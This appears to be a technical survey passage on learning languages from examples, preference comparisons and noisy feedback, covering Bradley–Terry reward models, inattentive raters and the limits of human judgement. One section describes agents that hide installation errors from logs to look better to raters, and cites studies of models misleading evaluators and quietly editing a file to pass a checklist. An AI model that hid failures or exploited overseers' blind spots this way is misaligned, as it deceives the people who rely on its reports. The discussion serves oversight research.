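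Mansouri and colleagues give the exact condition for certification with queries. For each target, there must be a finite set of "yes" answers and a finite set of "no" answers such that all candidates that fit these answers share infinitely many strings. If a class meets this condition, some generator is stable on it even without queries.

A generator can certify an output without identifying the target. Pattern languages whose variables may stand for the empty string are an example. Reidenbach proved that, with a two-symbol alphabet, no learner can identify all of them from text, even if the patterns consist only of variables. But if one of these variable-only languages contains 01, it also contains 0011, 000111 and every other string made by repeating each symbol the same number of times, because we can repeat the symbols in whatever strings the variables stood for. A single non-empty example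 from such a language therefore gives the generator an infinite set of strings that are certain to be valid.

How soon a generator can certify its output depends on who chooses the examples. Mansouri and colleagues call a finite set of correct examples a teaching set if the generator is sure to succeed once it has seen them all, whatever else it has seen. The two languages in the earlier example share only 1, 2 and 3, and one continues with even numbers while the other continues with odd ones. An adversary can delay the generator by showing the shared numbers first. If the target is the language that continues with even numbers, a teacher can show 8 immediately, and the generator can then certify the set of even numbers above 3. For any class with finitely many languages, one well-chosen example from the target language is enough for certification.

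For infinite classes, certification may require more examples. Mansouri and colleagues use two infinite sets, A and B, with no strings in common. Their class contains the union of A and B, every language made up of A and at most n − 1 strings from B, and every language made up of B and at most n − 1 strings from A. If the generator sees n − 1 strings from A, the language could still be B plus those strings. An nth string from A rules this out and makes all of A safe to generate. So certification takes n well-chosen examples, and n can be as large as we like. If the generator only has to succeed eventually, without certifying anything, one example is enough for any countable class.

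If a class lacks the required finite evidence, no stopping rule can guarantee that the released version is valid, even if the developer can ask as many questions as they like before stopping. The rule must stop after finitely many examples and answers, and some candidate that fits them all would make that version invalid.

Developers can still estimate how often a model makes mistakes. If at least 1% of its outputs were wrong, the chance that 300 independent random outputs would all be correct would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. If all 300 are correct, that is good evidence of a low error rate on the kind of prompts tested. A certificate in Mansouri and colleagues' sense would guarantee every string in an infinite set, including strings the model might produce only once in a billion answers.

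## Do preference comparisons say as much as labelled errors?

Comparisons are the main signal in RLHF, but they rank answers without showing whether any of them is acceptable. If a learner guesses too large a language, a single "no" label on one of the extra strings can refute the guess, but even truthful comparisons of every possible pair may never do so.

### A ranking without a cutoff

The following example follows directly from Gold's theorem, though it does not come from the literature. Suppose the class consists of N and all the sets {0,…,c}, and the judges always prefer the smaller of two numbers. They never prefer an invalid number to a valid one. If the target is {0,1,2}, every valid number is smaller than every invalid one, and if the target is N, there are no invalid numbers.

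The judges prefer 2 to 5 and 5 to 9 whatever the target is, so a learner could write down the result of every comparison before seeing any data. If some learner could identify the class from a text and all the comparisons, another learner could identify it from the text alone by filling in the comparisons itself. Gold's theorem shows that no learner can identify the class from text alone, so the comparisons don't help.

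All the targets produce the same ranking of the numbers. They differ in where the valid answers end in that ranking, and a learner can't find this cutoff from comparisons.

Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, found the same problem in a statistical setting. Their learner tries to estimate an unknown parameter θ of a distribution from numbers drawn at random from it. A judge scores each number by its log-likelihood, which measures how typical it is of the distribution, and calls it good if the score passes a threshold. For the exponential distribution, the log-likelihood of x is log θ − θx, which falls as x grows, whatever the value of θ. A judge who compares two numbers therefore always prefers the smaller one, so the comparisons contain no information about θ.

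Good-or-bad labels contain some information about θ, because the point where "good" turns into "bad" depends on θ. With n labelled samples, the error in the estimate of θ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n. Two values of θ can share the same cutoff, but we can tell from the samples themselves which is right.

Comparisons can also be more informative than labels. Suppose the learner has to find the centre of a bell curve, and the judge prefers whichever of two numbers is closer to that centre. Each comparison then shows which side of the two numbers' midpoint the centre is on. If the threshold for labelling numbers good or bad is so strict that every number is bad, or so lax that none is, the labels give no information about the centre, but the comparisons still locate it.

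In Gold's setting, a complete set of labels is already enough to learn every countable class of languages, so comparisons can't make more of them learnable. But an assistant's developers usually want good answers, not just acceptable ones, and labels can't show which of two acceptable answers is better.

### Questions that reveal the cutoff

Judges can reveal the cutoff if they are asked a slightly different question. Suppose the text has already shown that 2 is valid, and the target is either N or {0,1,2}.

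| Question | Reply if the target is N | Reply if the target is {0,1,2} |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better, 2 or 5? | 2 | 2 |
| Which is better, 2 or 5, or are both acceptable? | both acceptable | 2 |
| Which is better, 5 or 9, or is neither acceptable? | 5 | neither |
| Is 5 acceptable? | yes | no |

The second question works because the learner already knows that 2 is valid. If the judge replies "both acceptable", the learner can conclude that 5 is valid too, and if the judge prefers 2, that 5 is invalid. A plain "tie" option would be less useful without a known valid answer, since a tie between 5 and 9 could mean either that both are valid or that both are invalid.

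Another solution is to show judges only pairs with one valid and one invalid answer, and to tell the learner this. If the judges never prefer an invalid answer to a valid one, and they choose 2 over 5, the learner can conclude that 2 is valid and 5 is not.

Each of these changes turns a comparison into a label, so the earlier limits on labels still apply. In particular, a bounded number of such questions can't make the class learnable.

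But ordinary comparisons can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed that comparisons reduce learning a classifier to finding a threshold. Their algorithm sorts a batch of items using comparisons, divides the sorted list into groups, and searches for the threshold by labelling a few items from a group and taking a majority vote. If the comparisons and labels contain no errors, about ten thousand comparisons will sort 1,000 answers, and a binary search then finds the threshold with about ten labels. The number of labels doesn't depend on how complicated the class of possible classifiers is, although the number of comparisons does.

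Comparisons are useful when labels are difficult to obtain. Xu and colleagues give the example of materials scientists, who may find it hard to predict how a material will turn out but easy to tell which of two sets of conditions is more promising.

The search depends on a finite batch. In the running example, the learner already knows the ranking and could ask about 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the cutoff is near a million, the learner would get its first "no" after about 20 questions, but if the target is N, it would never get one.

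### Pairs that differ, with the direction hidden

In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li and colleagues study pairs of strings in which exactly one belongs to the target, but the learner doesn't know which. An ordinary preference, by contrast, shows which of two answers someone prefers, but both may be valid or both invalid. Contrastive pairs can come from people who report that two items belong in different groups, when labelling each item would be costly or sensitive.

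The learner receives an endless list of such pairs. Every string in the target appears at least once, but some invalid strings may never appear. If the target contained every possible string, no such pair would exist, so to keep N in the running example we have to add a possible string that belongs to no language in the class, such as −1.

The adversary can then pair every valid number with −1, presenting {0,−1}, {1,−1} and so on. The learner knows that −1 is the invalid member of each pair, so the list gives it the same information as a text, and Gold's adversary can still prevent it from identifying the language. Contrastive pairs help here only if they include invalid numbers other than −1.

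Li and colleagues proved exactly when a learner can identify a countable class from contrastive pairs, leaving aside the empty language and the language of all strings. The class must meet two conditions:

- A learner can identify it from text, which means that every language has a tell-tale set.
- Whenever neither of two languages contains the other, every possible string is in at least one of them, and at least one string is in both.

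The second condition rules out two languages that could produce the same list of pairs. A pair fits both languages if it contains a string in both and a string in neither, or a string only in the first and a string only in the second. For example, if the languages are the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 among the positive whole numbers, the pairs {2,3}, {4,9} and {8,15} fit both, as do {6,1} and {12,1}. An adversary can present every multiple of 2 or 3 in such pairs, so no learner can tell which language is the target. With a text, a learner could identify the target from the first number that is a multiple of only one of 2 and 3.

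If the target is either the set of all natural numbers except 3 or the set of all except 5, a pair containing a number in both sets, such as 0, identifies the target. No number is outside both sets, so no partner for 0 fits both. Its partner must be 3 if the target is the first set and 5 if it is the second.

With these languages excluded, contrastive pairs therefore identify strictly fewer classes than text does. A learner can't identify the missing classes by guessing which member of each pair is valid. For example, the pairs {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and so on fit both the set of even numbers and the set of odd numbers, and no set of guesses is right for both.

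Learning from pairs can also make generation impossible. A generator that sees this list can't succeed for both targets, because no number is both even and odd. A generator given a text could succeed for either target. For a finite class, Li and colleagues found that generation from pairs is possible exactly when any languages that could share a complete list of pairs have infinitely many strings in common. This test is not enough for infinite classes. They construct a countable class on which every generator fails, although every finite part of the class has a successful generator.

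### Corrupted pairs

Contrastive pairs can be better than text when some of the data are wrong. One example is learning the class of all sets that lack exactly one natural number. If a text may contain a single error, an adversary can list all the natural numbers. That list has exactly one error whichever set in the class is the target, so no learner can identify the target.

In a list of contrastive pairs, every correct pair contains the missing number, since it is the only invalid one. Suppose the number 3 is missing and the list begins {3,0}, {3,1}, {0,4}, {3,2}, {3,4}, {3,5}. The third pair is corrupted, because both of its numbers are valid. The number 3 is absent only from that pair, while every other number is absent from at least four. A learner that always names the number absent from the fewest pairs so far eventually succeeds if finitely many pairs are corrupted, even if it doesn't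 know how many.

For other classes, the number of corrupted pairs matters. Suppose the learner knows that there are at most k. Li and colleagues showed that the two earlier conditions then become stricter:

- Two languages, neither of which contains the other, must between them include every string and have at least 2k + 1 strings in common.
- Each language must have a finite tell-tale set from which every smaller language in the class lacks at least 2k + 1 strings.

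For example, let one language contain the numbers 0 to 4 and all larger even numbers, and another the numbers 0 to 4 and all larger odd numbers. They share five numbers, so a learner can tell them apart if at most two pairs are corrupted, but not if three can be. A shared number paired with a larger odd number fits only the first language, and one paired with a larger even number fits only the second. The adversary can pair three of the shared numbers with odd numbers and the other two with even ones. This list has two corrupted pairs if the first language is the target and three if the second is, so it is allowed for both languages when the limit is three.

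If the learner knows only that the number of corrupted pairs is finite, the languages must share infinitely many strings and no language may contain another. Suppose the candidate languages are the even numbers and the set of all natural numbers except 1. If the second is the target, every odd number above 1 must appear in a pair with 1. Those pairs would be errors if the target were the even numbers, so a learner that doesn't know the maximum number of errors can't tell whether it is seeing errors or evidence for the larger language.

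When the data may contain errors, neither signal is always better. For every k ≥ 1, some classes are learnable from pairs with up to k errors but not from texts with up to k errors, and for other classes the reverse is true.

No learner can cope with an unlimited number of corrupted pairs if an adversary places them, even if they become extremely rare. The adversary can fill most of the list with repeats of one pair that fits two languages, and occasionally insert a pair that fits only one of them. The same list then contains very few errors for either language, so the learner can't tell which language is correct. The proportion of errors is therefore a poor guide to whether a learner can succeed. For classes in which the sets of invalid strings are small and don't overlap, Li and colleagues show that a learner succeeds if the number of valid strings shown by correct pairs stays far enough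 ahead of the number of corrupted pairs.

### Bradley–Terry scores and the missing constant

The formula given earlier for reward models is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers x and y to the same prompt have scores r(x) and r(y), and σ is the logistic function, then

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. If judges only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. Suppose two answers to a legal question have scores of 4 and 2, and two poems have scores of 1 and −1. Subtracting 5 from both legal scores gives −1 and −3, which fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the better legal answer is acceptable, or whether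 it is better than the better poem. Even within one prompt, if no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, each group has its own constant.

A system doesn't need the constant to find the best answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that if people choose according to this model and see everything relevant, their choice probabilities determine the total reward of each course of action up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour. In the running example, a system that always gives the judges' favourite number outputs 0, which is valid for every target. But the system does need the constant to check whether its best answer is good enough, or to find all the valid answers.

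Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the constant by letting judges reject every answer. They give rejection a score of zero, so an answer's score is the logarithm of the odds that a judge chooses it over rejection. If judges choose an answer three times as often as they reject everything, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive score means the answer is acceptable for that prompt, and a negative score means it isn't. The standard can vary between prompts, since judges may accept small flaws in a poem that they wouldn't accept in a factual answer.

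Rho and Lee tested this on a task of writing text with positive sentiment. The usual method generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score, even if all of them are bad. It produced more than twice as many unacceptable outputs when N was 32 as when N was 1. Their method generates answers in small batches and stops when one is good enough, or declines to answer if none is. When they tuned it for reliability, it reduced these failures by 70%. They also point out that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, let judges mark both responses as invalid, but those comparisons were removed during preparation instead of being used to train the reward model.

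The Bradley–Terry model may also fail to fit the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits if and only if each answer can be given a positive number so that the odds of people preferring one answer to another equal the ratio of their numbers. If people prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the model requires that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1. If those odds are only 2 to 1, no set of scores fits all three preferences. Training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real preferences on average, giving more weight to pairs that judges compared more often. The scores can therefore depend on which pairs the developers chose to compare.

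### When inconsistent judges are more informative

Judges who choose partly at random can give the learner more information than the perfectly consistent judges in the first example, who gave it none. A consistent judge who prefers 2 to 5 gives the same reply whether 2 is much better or only slightly better. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the better answer more often when the difference is larger, so how often they choose it reveals the size of the difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that noisy comparisons of this kind can determine more about a reward function than noiseless ones, which reveal only an order.

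Decisions involving risk depend on how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an action has an even chance of winning some reward or losing 10. If the safe option is worth 0, the gamble is worthwhile only when the win is worth more than 10. Noiseless comparisons would show that people prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the win is worth 1 or 100.

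Suppose that a valid answer has a reward of 1, an invalid answer has a reward of 0, and nothing else affects the judges. The text has shown that 2 is valid, and the learner has to determine whether 5 is too. If 5 is invalid, judges prefer 2 with probability σ(1), or about 73%. If 5 is valid, they are equally likely to choose either. The learner can collect many comparisons of 2 and 5 and check whether judges chose 2 closer to 73% or 50% of the time.

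By Hoeffding's inequality, about 140 independent comparisons are enough to provide one label with 95% confidence. For n independent comparisons, the chance that the observed share differs from the true probability by at least t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The two probabilities are 0.231 apart, so the learner chooses correctly if its estimate is off by less than half of that, about 0.1155. With t = 0.1155, the bound falls below 5% at n = 139.

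If the learner never has to stop, it can test more and more numbers this way and repeat each comparison more and more times. With enough repeats, it makes only finitely many mistakes, with probability one. It then has the equivalent of an informant and can identify every countable class, including the one for which consistent comparisons were useless.

But this works only because the learner knows what else affects the choices. Suppose the target is N, but judges also like small numbers, which gives 2 an advantage of one unit over 5. They choose 2 about 73% of the time, even though both answers are valid. Unless the learner knows how much the judges like small numbers, it is no better off than before.

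Noisy comparisons can reveal something that noiseless ones hide, but noise also slows learning. In Jourdan and Flammarion's setting, exact labels let the error shrink in proportion to about 1/n. If judges assign the labels at random according to the logistic function, the error of the standard methods shrinks in proportion to only 1/√n.

### What an even split means

The calculation above treats an even split as a sign that both answers are valid. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may also split evenly because they haven't noticed an important difference. An answer can be fluent and well organised but contain an error that takes an hour to find. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over another is

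default + attention × difference in reward.

The default term covers habits such as choosing the first answer or the longer one. The attention term is a multiplier that can vary between pairs, and it is small when the difference between the two answers is hard to see.

If the default is zero and attention is 0.1, judges prefer a valid answer to an invalid one only 52.5% of the time, instead of 73%. A learner that expects judges to prefer the valid answer 73% of the time will conclude that both answers are valid, and more comparisons will only make it more confident. A learner that knew how low the attention was could still detect the invalid answer, but by the same use of Hoeffding's inequality it would need about 11,800 comparisons instead of 139. Xing proves that choice frequencies alone can't generally separate reward, attention and defaults, so the learner would need to find out the attention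 level from another source.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, where A is better than B and B is better than C. For instance, suppose people prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 52% of the time, and B to C 62% of the time, because C's faults are easy to notice next to B. If judges compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total share of wins. B has 48 + 62 = 110 points and A has 52 + 52 = 104, so the model ranks B first.

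Xing looked for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. The votes had cyclic patterns that were too large to be sampling noise and that no single set of scores could reproduce. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but the votes alone don't show that it did. In a separate set of visual comparisons, the time people took to decide gave information about the size of the difference that individual choices did not.

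An even split can also hide disagreement between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study three properties of a comparison: the average preference, the amount of lasting disagreement between people, and the share of people who would rather choose neither answer. They prove that when people must choose and nobody records who made each choice, the data determine only the average preference. The table shows three situations that all produce an even split.

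| Situation | Two different people disagree | The same person disagrees with their earlier choice | People who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference that varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers need to ask the same people twice to separate the second situation from the others, and to let them abstain to separate the third. They might then average the answers in the first case, offer different answers to different people in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

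Saravanan and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which the three cases had matching average preferences. A rule that used only forced choices did little better than chance at picking the right response, even with 512 choices per comparison. When only repeats or only abstentions were added, two of the cases were still confused with each other. Adding both reliably identified all three.

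Repeated comparisons can't always replace a label. If half the judges believe that 5 is valid and the other half prefer 2 because they believe 5 isn't, asking more judges will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't show which half is right.

### Letting people say that they can't decide

Priorities can also conflict within one person, and *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models people who have several priorities and no fixed way of trading them off. Someone designing a rule for emergencies might be unable to choose between saving a thousand strangers and saving their own mother because they feel strongly about both. Someone else might be unable to choose between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag because they don't care about either. If both have to choose, their answers may look equally random.

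In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learner that made a wrong assumption about how undecided people choose lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and only a little on others. When people could report that they were undecided, the learner often needed considerably fewer questions. This helped even if people didn't say whether they were torn or indifferent, because indecision is evidence about how their priorities compare.

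Some priorities don't show up in comparisons of individual cases. A person may want a rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately, but whether a choice in one case fits that priority depends on what the rule does in all the others. Flanigan and Si prove that for the strongest priorities of this kind, comparisons made one case at a time can't even reveal that the priority exists. Labels on individual answers would have the same problem, because two sets of decisions can both contain only acceptable choices even if one set places nearly all the harm on the same people.

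## What is learned when human judgements are mistaken or incomplete?

A correct "no" can refute a guess that is too large, but a mistaken "no" can make a learner discard the target language. The harm depends more on how mistakes arise than on how many there are. Raters may slip at random, so asking again gives another chance of a correct judgement. They may make a limited number of arbitrary mistakes, which can fall wherever they do the most damage. Or they may misjudge the same answer every time.

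### Random, arbitrary and consistent mistakes

Repeating a question can remove random mistakes. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 11 judges is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. As with noisy comparisons, a learner that can keep asking forever can repeat each question more and more often so that, with probability one, it eventually stops making mistakes and can follow Gold's procedure for an informant. It only needs to know an upper bound below one half on the error rate.

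A finite number of arbitrary mistakes is also harmless if judges keep relabelling every string. The learner can trust the latest label for each string, because true labels eventually replace all the false ones. But if each string gets only one label, a single mistake can make it impossible to identify the language. Suppose judges say "yes" to 0, 1 and 2 and "no" to every other number. If one label may be false, the target could be {0,1,2} or {0,1,2,3}, and the labels can't settle which.

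When judges make consistent mistakes, the learner converges to the set of answers they approve instead of the target language, provided that set is in the class. If the target is {0,1,2} but judges always approve 3, the learner names {0,1,2,3}, and asking more judges only adds evidence for this language. If they approve 7 but reject 3 to 6, no candidate fits and Gold's procedure never settles on a language. Choosing the candidate that best fits the data, as in agnostic identification, would still fit the judges' verdicts instead of the truth.

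Agreement between raters is a poor measure of their accuracy. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of yes-or-no questions, since they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Two raters who make the same mistakes can agree on every question and still be wrong about a whole category of answers.

### Answers that raters cannot judge

More feedback can't correct a blind spot, as a simple case shows. Suppose the target is either K, a set of acceptable answers, or K plus one extra answer x, such as a program with a well-hidden security flaw. Raters can't tell whether x is acceptable and always approve it, so their labels, comparisons and example answers are the same for both targets. A learner that follows a fixed rule therefore makes the same guesses in both cases and is right in at most one. A learner that guesses at random still fails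 at least half the time for at least one target, because its chances of settling on K and on the larger set add up to at most one.

A truthful text would separate these two targets, because x would eventually appear in the text if it were acceptable. More raters of the same kind can't separate them, so the learner needs evidence that doesn't depend on those raters' judgement, such as the result of attacking the program or the opinion of someone who can find the flaw.

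A generator may not need to determine whether x is valid. If it is known that raters can't judge x, the generator can avoid x and output other members of K, which are valid either way. This fails only when the items raters can't judge are so numerous that the possible targets have too few members in common. For example, if raters approve every number, and the target is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, no number is valid in both cases. Maximising approval does not by itself lead a system to avoid x, because x scores as well as any valid output.

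The same caution is possible when people's judgements are consistent with several reward functions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option whose lowest reward, across all the reward functions that fit the feedback, is highest. If x could be worth 1 or −100, and another answer is certainly worth 0.8, the system should give the other answer. This limits the damage from missing information but doesn't supply it, and it works only if some option is tolerable under every reward function that fits the feedback.

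### False examples in a text

The theory of generation has detailed results on arbitrary mistakes in the examples themselves. In *Generation from Noisy Examples*, Raman and Raman (2025) let the adversary insert a finite number of false examples into a text. The adversary must present every string of the target, but the generator doesn't know which examples are false or how many there are. Raman and Raman proved that a generator can still succeed on every countable class of infinite languages.

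*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument that a generator can still succeed when finitely many of its examples are false. A text for the target language K that includes these false examples is an error-free text for a slightly larger language, K plus the false examples. The generator can therefore add to its list of candidates every language that differs from an existing one by finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually outputs only new strings from the larger language. Once all the false examples have appeared, they no longer count as new, so every later output belongs to K. The argument doesn't help a learner that must name the target, because the learner can't tell K from the larger language.

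False examples increase the number of examples a generator needs. The two languages in an earlier section share only 1, 2 and 3, and then one continues with even numbers and the other with odd ones. Four distinct examples were enough when all of them were true. If one may be false, then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fit both languages, and the generator needs a sixth. For any class of q languages with at most n false examples, nq + d + 1 distinct examples are enough by Raman and Raman's argument, where d is the largest finite number of strings that any group of these languages has in common. Each language that could still be the true one lacks at most n of the examples, so at least d + 1 examples belong to all such languages. These languages must then share infinitely many strings, and the generator can safely use any of them.

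In an infinite class, one false example can remove every such bound. In one of Raman and Raman's classes, each language leaves out a single prime p, along with −p, −p², −p³ and so on, but contains every other prime and the negatives of its powers. If a clean text begins with 7, the target can't be the language that leaves out 7, so −7, −49 and −343 are all valid. But if one example may be false, it could be 7. However many primes appear in the text, they don't guarantee that any particular new string is valid. The generator can still succeed eventually, because the class is countable.

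For some uncountable classes, a single false example makes generation impossible. Bai and colleagues construct a class from two types of sets of integers:

- sets that contain 0 and every integer from some point upwards, plus any other integers;
- sets that contain every negative integer but not 0, plus any other integers.

Given a text with no false or missing examples, a generator can succeed by counting down through the negative integers and switching to counting upwards if 0 appears. An adversary who can insert one false example can present 0 whatever the target is. The appearance of 0 was the generator's only clue to the target, and without it the adversary can defeat the generator by the method described earlier for a similar class. One missing example can be just as harmful, because the adversary can instead leave 0 out of the text.

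It also matters whether the generator knows how many examples may be false. In another class from Bai and colleagues, each set contains either all the natural numbers from some number upwards, or all the negative integers together with any set of natural numbers. If the generator knows that at most i examples are false, it can output larger and larger natural numbers until −1, −2, …, −(i+1) have all appeared as examples. At least one of these must be genuine, so the target contains all the negative integers, and the generator can switch to outputting those.

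No rule works if the only guarantee is that the number of false examples is finite. The negative integers presented so far could always be mistakes, so the adversary can use the same method again to force the generator to keep trying natural numbers.

Both classes are uncountable, so they don't contradict Raman and Raman's theorem. Neither failure can happen if every candidate language has a finite description.

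People don't stop making mistakes after a finite number, which is a more serious problem for real training data. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that generation is still possible for every countable class if the share of false examples falls towards zero, even if infinitely many valid strings never appear. If the share can stay at a fixed level, however low, generation fails for some finite classes.

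For example, suppose there are 100 languages, each containing every natural number except those with one particular pair of final digits. The adversary lists all the natural numbers in order, so only about 1% of the examples are false, whichever language is the target. Because the list is the same for every target, the generator's outputs are too. Each output is missing from one of the 100 languages, so for at least one target the generator keeps making mistakes forever. The false examples do so much harm because they are consistent. If the target excludes numbers ending in 37, all the false examples end in 37, and they appear as often as numbers with any other ending.

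Covering a positive share of the target is harder still. Mehrotra and colleagues found that it remains possible with finitely many false examples, but infinitely many make it impossible for some classes, even if the share of false examples falls to zero. It becomes possible again with a falling share of false examples if the adversary must present valid strings in roughly a fixed order, such as from easy to hard. Developers sometimes order training data this way.

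### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may give wrong feedback because they cannot see important parts of a system's behaviour. A 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations by Casper and colleagues discussed this problem briefly, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* analysed it mathematically the following year. In its model, the rater sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what the system did. The rater then compares observations by the average reward expected under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if the rater had seen everything.

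In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. The illustrative numbers below are for a rater who, when the log is empty, thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't attempt the installation.

| What the agent did | What the log shows | True reward | Reward the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and left the error visible | Error message | −5 | −5 |
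| Failed and hid the error | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |
| Did not try | Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding a failure is worse than reporting it, but the reward model scores hiding it 4.4 points higher. With these rewards, hiding errors would stop increasing the reward only if the rater believed that at least five in six empty logs came from hidden failures.

This incentive exists whenever the best-looking behaviour isn't the best behaviour. A system's apparent score equals its true score, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. Suppose training produces the system with the highest apparent score. If neither this system nor the truly best one is best by both measures, the trained system has a higher apparent score but a lower true score than the truly best one. Raters must therefore overestimate the trained system more, or underestimate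 it less. The paper calls the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. The theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observation and that the system learns from unlimited comparisons.

Overjustification can happen when raters are too suspicious. For example, suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log. If raters assume that a missing message means the agent skipped the task, training rewards the agent for filling the log with unnecessary detail, even though users dislike long logs.

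Human raters have also approved failures that they couldn't recognise. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so training reinforced the wrong behaviour. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' programs and answers to questions. In another 2024 study, by Denison and colleagues, a language model changed a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator treated a checklist as complete. An experiment with a simulated evaluator can show that a model will exploit a blind spot, but not how common such blind spots are among people.

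### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers know what a rater believes, they can apply the feedback to the behaviour the rater had in mind. When someone approves a robot hand's action because they think it has grasped the ball, their approval is good evidence that they want it to grasp the ball. The system can learn that goal even though the hand did not grasp the ball.

Some ambiguity may remain even if the developers know the rater's beliefs exactly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows that the comparisons then determine the total reward of each course of action, except for an added constant and any change that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks both cases equally likely and values a success at 10 on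 average. Both cases might be worth 10, or a success might be worth 110 with suppressed messages and −90 without. The feedback fits both possibilities, but in the second, the best policy is to suppress messages. The example with unnecessary detail has no such ambiguity, because only a change of zero to every total averages to zero for every observation.

The paper tests this correction with simulated raters in four versions of the installation tasks. Standard RLHF learned the best action in none of them. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account learned it in three, and remaining ambiguity explains the failure in the fourth. The theory predicted ambiguity in one of the successful cases too, so that success was partly luck. The paper also proves that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

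People don't hold beliefs about every step a complex system takes, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a smaller number of features. They assume a person's score for an answer is the sum of the features the person thinks it has, each weighted by how much the person values that feature. In their programming example, a rater judges four pieces of code. The table shows what the rater believes about each, with scores added here for illustration.

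| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Code D shows that validity is worth 5. A then implies that a syntax error is worth −3, and B that simplicity is worth 1. But D contains a security vulnerability that the rater missed. Since the rater believes none of the code has a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how much the rater minds one. A reward function that gives points for vulnerabilities would fit the scores perfectly.

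One more example is enough to correct this. Suppose the rater notices a vulnerability in otherwise similar code E and gives E −15. A vulnerability must then be worth −20, so the system can infer that D also deserves −15, although the rater gave it 5. The rater doesn't have to find the vulnerability in D, but the system needs the information that the rater missed it. If the system treated both vulnerabilities as noticed, it would have two programs with the same features but scores of 5 and −15, which no set of values could explain.

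In general, the rater's beliefs about the examples must vary in enough independent ways to determine the value of every relevant combination of features. Prior knowledge can replace some of the examples. Lang and Forré give the example of learning which stories a child would like, when it is already known that children's values for scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites. The learner can work out how much the child likes scariness without showing them a scary story.

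The difficulty is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The belief model wouldn't have to use the same features as the rater, as long as it could reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the rater's beliefs allow. This is a proposal for future experiments. A more flexible belief model may also leave more ambiguity than the true one.

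Mistakes can even be informative when the learner knows how the person goes wrong. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a dangerous hole whatever rewards are available, so a learner can't tell from their path which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner who knows about the optimism can tell which one it is.

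### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it is impossible to learn both people's preferences and their mistakes from the same data without further assumptions. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's errors of reasoning. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

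For example, the following explanations fit everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing in particular and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to do anything else, and always fails.

These explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct. The choice matters to a system that acts on the person's behalf because, whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

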